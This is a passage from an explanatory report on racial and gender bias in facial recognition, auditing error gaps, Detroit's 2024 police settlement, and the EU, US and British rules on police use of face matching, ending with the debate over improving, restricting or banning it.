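An auditor needs to be able to test the version of the system that customers use, at the threshold they use. Otherwise the company can dispute the result, as Amazon did in 2019. Similarity scores are more useful than answers alone, because they let the auditor calculate error rates at any threshold. The auditor should also test the customer's own gallery where possible. The Federation points out that NIST's tests can't detect bias that comes from a customer's gallery, because NIST uses its own photos.

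The auditor also needs to know the right answers. In face matching, that means knowing who is in each photo. In gender classification, it means asking people their gender instead of judging it from their appearance.

Finding enough Black women is often the hardest part. Suppose the true false positive rate is 1% for white women and 3% for Black women, and the auditor runs one search for each woman. With *n* women in each group, the margin of error for the gap is about:

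1.96 × √[(0.01 × 0.99 + 0.03 × 0.97) ÷ n]

With 60 women in each group, the margin is 5 percentage points. The true gap is 2 points, so the auditor would probably find no significant difference, even though Black women face three times the risk. To have an 80% chance of detecting the gap, she would need about 765 women in each group, which reduces the margin to 1.4 points. If the rates were 1% and 2%, she would need about 2,300 in each group.

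Running more searches for the same 60 women helps less than it seems to, because a woman with a lookalike in the gallery may produce the same false match every time. A law that demands only "no significant gap" therefore rewards companies for running small tests. A better rule would require the company to show that the gap is below a stated limit, so that a small, uncertain test would count against the product.

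European privacy law can make such samples harder to collect because it treats race as sensitive data. The EU widened an exception in July 2026. The new Article 4a of its AI Act lets developers and users of AI process sensitive data to find and correct bias, but only if this is strictly necessary and no other data, including artificial data, would work. The article appears in *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke.

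Developers must also not share the data with other parties, and must delete it once they have corrected the bias. These conditions protect the people in the photos but could obstruct independent audits. A developer can't simply give its race-labelled photos to an outside auditor, and it may have to collect new ones to test the next version.

### Detroit's 2024 settlement

In *Civil Rights Advocates Achieve the Nation’s Strongest Police Department Policy*, the ACLU describes Detroit's police policy on facial recognition as the strongest in the United States. The ACLU helped negotiate the policy, so it is partly praising its own work. Detroit adopted it to settle a lawsuit by Robert Williams, whom its police had wrongly arrested for shoplifting. The city also paid him $300,000, according to Insurance Journal's *Detroit Agrees to $300K Settlement in Wrongful Shoplifting Accusation Case* (2024).

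The terms accompany the *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal with Prejudice* (2024) from the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan. The table compares the main terms with what happened to Williams and to Porcha Woodruff, who was pregnant when the same police force arrested her for carjacking.

| Rule | What it would have changed |
|---|---|
| Police may search only for suspects in violent crimes and first-degree home invasion | No search in Williams's case, which concerned shoplifting |
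| Examiners must reject a picture that is unsuitable | Possibly no search in Woodruff's case, where a hat hid part of the face |
| Police need independent, reliable evidence against a suspect before a line-up | No line-up for Woodruff on the strength of the match |
| Only an eyewitness may view a photo line-up | The insurance employee could not have picked Williams |
| A match and a line-up together are not enough for an arrest | Police would have needed other evidence against Woodruff |
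| The report on the match must accompany any warrant request | The magistrate would have seen the weaknesses of the picture |

The officer who runs a line-up must not know which person is the suspect, and nobody may tell the witness that police used facial recognition. The report on a match must include the original picture, any changes police made to it, and a warning that the result is always wrong if the culprit isn't in the database.

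Another required detail is how many other photos of the same person the database holds. If it holds five photos of a woman and the software matched only an old one, investigators have a reason to doubt the match.

Two examiners and a supervisor must agree on each lead, but this is probably one of the weaker safeguards, because three people had also approved the choice of Woodruff. The requirement for independent evidence is stronger.

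The city also agreed to review arrests and warrants that followed a face match between February 2017 and August 2023. If the review found an arrest or warrant that lacked independent evidence, police had to notify the prosecutor. The court can enforce the settlement until June 2028, and for those four years the police may not propose weakening the new protections. An officer who breaks the facial recognition policy can lose their job.

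It is hard to tell whether the policy has prevented wrongful arrests. Few cases were publicly known before 2024, so several years without a new one would prove little. The policy also does not change the software's error gap.

### Warrants, serious crimes and notice

Most other US police forces work under weaker rules, or no rules specific to facial recognition. The Federation reports that, as of March 2026, Montana and Utah require warrants for face searches. Maryland limits searches to specified serious crimes and requires notice to defence lawyers. San Francisco and Boston ban police use, and Portland bans private use in public places.

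A warrant requirement makes police explain to a judge why they need a search, which should discourage casual use. But the judge approves the search before the software returns any names, so the warrant doesn't make a false match less likely.

Limiting searches to serious crimes reduces false matches because police run fewer searches. However, the people they still wrongly match face the most serious accusations. Detroit police could probably still run a search in a case like Woodruff's, because carjacking is a form of robbery.

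Notice lets a defence lawyer ask about the quality of the picture and the other candidates on the list. It might have shortened Christopher Gatlin's time in jail. But it comes too late to prevent an arrest, and it doesn't help someone whom police question and release without charge.

The Federation suggests stronger penalties, such as barring evidence from court if police broke the search rules. It also proposes minimum similarity scores, objective standards for picture quality, and published counts of searches and errors.

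No general federal law governs police face searches. Members of Congress have proposed a bill to suspend government use of facial recognition unless Congress expressly authorises that use, but it had not become law by March 2026. The FBI's own rules require trained examiners to review searches and investigators to corroborate any lead.

### The EU's bans and postponed duties

The EU's AI Act bans some uses of facial recognition and imposes testing and oversight duties on others. Amendments known as the Digital Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). They postponed most duties for "high-risk" systems, which include software that identifies people remotely by their faces. The dates below come mainly from the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

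| Rule | Date |
|---|---|
| Bans on certain face databases, guessing race from faces and most live police identification | 2 February 2025 |
| Duty to tell people that software is categorising them by their faces or bodies | 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk duties for new face-identification systems | 2 December 2027 |
| Equivalent safety rules for AI in machinery, including robots | 2 August 2028 |
| High-risk duties for older systems that public authorities use | 2 August 2030 |

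The first ban covers AI systems that build face databases by collecting pictures indiscriminately from the internet or security cameras. It is aimed at databases like that of Clearview, a US company that claims to hold more than 70 billion images from the internet.

The Act also bans police from identifying people in real time in public places, except to search for missing people and victims of crimes such as trafficking, to prevent a terrorist attack or an imminent threat to life, or to find suspects in certain serious crimes. A judge or independent authority must approve each use, though in an emergency police can start first and request approval within 24 hours. The Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, notes that police cannot get round the ban by adding a short delay.

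Verfassungsblog's *AI Act and the Prohibition of Real-Time Biometric Identification* (2024) explains that this ban does not cover searches of stored pictures. Williams and Woodruff were both victims of that kind of search. From December 2027, *Article 26* (European Commission) will require police in the EU to seek approval for such a search within 48 hours. But the rule exempts the initial identification of a suspect based on facts directly linked to the offence, which probably covers a search like the one that returned Woodruff as a match.

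Police will also be barred from making a decision "based solely on" a match if that decision would harm someone legally. An arrest based only on a match followed by a line-up might satisfy that rule, whereas Detroit's policy specifically forbids it. The Act requires two qualified people to verify an identification separately, but national or EU lawmakers can exempt police and border agencies if they consider the check disproportionate.

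Under the Act, the European Commission's *Article 10* requires developers of high-risk systems to check their training and test data for biases that could lead to discrimination, take steps to correct them and use sufficiently representative data. However, *Article 13* requires developers to give customers results for specific groups only "when appropriate", and doesn't expressly require a separate figure for Black women.

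The Act lists exam-monitoring software as high-risk, so the testing rules should eventually help students whose faces it misses. Gender classification remains legal because the ban on guessing personal traits covers race and sexual orientation but not sex or gender. Since August 2026, anyone using gender classification has had to tell people that they are being classified, according to VdA, a Portuguese law firm.

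The ban on guessing race might also outlaw systems that estimate each person's race in order to choose a fairer threshold. The Act makes exceptions for law enforcement and for labelling lawfully acquired collections of photos, so developers should still be able to test for racial gaps.

The EU postponed the high-risk duties because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. That is a reasonable concern, since an audit needs an agreed method. But the delay lets a public authority keep using a matcher that was on the market before December 2027 without meeting these duties until August 2030, provided its maker doesn't significantly change the design.

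### Britain's planned watchdog

British police use facial recognition under a patchwork of general laws. After a consultation that ended in February 2026, the government promised a specific law in the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026). The law would cover the police and other public bodies and create an independent oversight body. The Home Office's announcement, *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), adds that in extreme cases the oversight body could ask a court to stop a force from using the technology.

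The plan requires rigorous, independent testing for bias by age, gender or race. This is more direct than the EU's duty to examine data, because it applies to the technology itself. But the announcement leaves out three details that will determine whether the rule protects Black women: the maximum gap allowed between groups, whether the results will be published, and whether the tests will cover race and gender in combination.

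The watchdog will also need a right to see test results promptly, because stronger powers won't help if nobody tells it about a problem. The ICO, Britain's existing data protection regulator, complained in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that it had only just learned of the bias in the police software, more than a year after police chiefs did.

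The British plan for live facial recognition is looser than the EU's law. It would require police to use the technology proportionately and let them do so when they believe wanted people could be in an area. The government has also paid to triple the number of camera vans. It plans a separate code for businesses, which could address false shoplifting alerts like Rite Aid's.

The Home Office says its new algorithm for searching stored pictures is "without bias" and that police forces can introduce it from 2027. Its December 2025 claim was narrower, covering only some settings, and no test could prove that an algorithm has no bias.

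The government's case for live facial recognition cameras rests partly on a trial in Croydon, south London, where they led to 173 arrests in six months. Recorded crime there fell by 10.5% from the year before. The arrests are a benefit if the police arrested the right people. Without figures for similar areas, though, we can't tell how much of the fall in crime came from the cameras.

### No test by demographic group for robots

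None of these US, EU or British rules currently requires a robot's maker to test it by demographic group or make it refuse physiognomic instructions.

The EU comes closest. The Digital Omnibus moved machinery out of the AI Act's main high-risk rules, but it requires the European Commission to add similar requirements to machinery law by August 2028. These must reflect the Act's rules on data, including the duty to check it for bias. They will apply only to high-risk AI that is a safety component or the machine itself.

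A vision system that stops a warehouse robot from hitting people would probably qualify, and its maker might then have to check whether it detects Black women as reliably as it detects other people. Software that only chooses which product to pack probably would not, because the Act excludes AI used solely for non-safety purposes such as automation or efficiency. A robot arm could therefore pack products showing Black women less often than other products and remain outside the rules. Even where the rules apply, they may require the maker to check the data but not to test how the finished robot treats each group.

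### Companies that stopped selling to police

Some companies imposed their own limits in June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd. IBM said it would stop offering general-purpose facial recognition. Amazon announced a one-year pause on police use of its face matching, and Microsoft said it would not sell facial recognition to US police departments until a national law regulated it.

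Amazon extended its pause indefinitely in 2021. Congress did not pass the law that Microsoft wanted. In 2023 IBM won a £54.7 million contract to build the Home Office a platform that included face matching. IBM said this was consistent with its promise because the platform was not for mass surveillance.

Specialist companies kept selling facial recognition to police after the halts, and the Federation names Clearview as one of the most widely used by US police. A company that stops selling can prevent its own product from causing wrongful arrests, but its customers may switch to a competitor with larger error gaps. The company can also end a voluntary halt whenever it wants.

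City bans have similar gaps. The *Washington Post* reported in 2024 that San Francisco police had asked other agencies to run face searches for them. Detroit partly addressed this problem by requiring outside agencies that ask its police for a search to meet Detroit's own limits. A city ban also can't stop federal agents from using their own software there.

### Improve, restrict or ban?

People who want to improve and certify the technology can point to products with small accuracy gaps between groups. If some companies can make such products, governments can refuse to buy from those that don't. A ban would also leave police more dependent on eyewitnesses, who are worse at recognising people of other races than people of their own. And millions of people choose to use face recognition for ordinary tasks, such as unlocking a phone, where better accuracy for Black women is useful.

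Certification is limited because it covers only how software performs under test conditions. Detroit police could have bought the best matcher available and still searched with a sideways picture of a woman in a hat. A certificate might even make a bad match more convincing to a detective or a jury.

Supporters of restriction argue that the rules should depend on what happens when the software is wrong. A woman can type a code if her phone doesn't recognise her, but a wrongful arrest is harder to undo. The Federation broadly agrees. It also wants better software, but argues that rules on use can reduce harm sooner and that lawmakers should be willing to ban some high-risk uses.

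How well a restriction holds depends on the institution that enforces it. British police dropped their stricter matching threshold after about a month. Detroit's policy is harder to reverse because a court can enforce it, but the court's power to do so expires in 2028.

For people who want a ban, accuracy may not be the main problem. The programmer Nabil Hassein argued in 2017 against making facial recognition work better on Black people, because the police and other powerful institutions would use it against them. After winning stricter rules in Detroit, Robert Williams said he would still prefer police to "not use it at all".

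More accurate facial recognition could make policing more unequal. Suppose two neighbourhoods, one mostly Black and one mostly white, have the same population and the same amount of crime, but police run 900 searches for suspects from the first and 100 for suspects from the second. If the software finds the right person in 50% of the first set and 80% of the second, it identifies 450 people from the Black neighbourhood and 80 from the white one. If an improved version finds 80% in both, it identifies 720 and 80. The error gap is gone, but police now identify nine times as many people from the Black neighbourhood as from the white one, up from less than six times.

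This argument applies most directly to missed matches. The largest gaps in NIST's tests are in false positives, and reducing those would spare innocent people without identifying more suspects. Still, police may search more often once they trust the software. The Federation also warns that knowing about mass surveillance can discourage people from protesting, and a system that correctly identifies every protester would discourage them more than an unreliable one.

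The main objection to bans is that they give up real benefits. The Federation reports that police in New Delhi used face recognition to identify almost 3,000 missing children. In the United States, the FBI worked with a national centre for missing children in 2023 to identify or arrest 68 trafficking suspects, and the centre has used a face recognition tool to find victims. These figures don't show how many of the children or suspects police would have found by other means, but even if the technology was essential in only a small fraction of cases, that would matter a great deal to the families.

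A ban can make exceptions for such cases. Amazon let organisations that look for missing children and trafficking victims keep using its software while it paused police use. Comparing a photo of a child in care with a gallery of missing children doesn't require a gallery of arrest photos or cameras in the street. Live searches are harder to separate from general surveillance, because a camera used to find one missing child has to scan the face of everyone who walks past.
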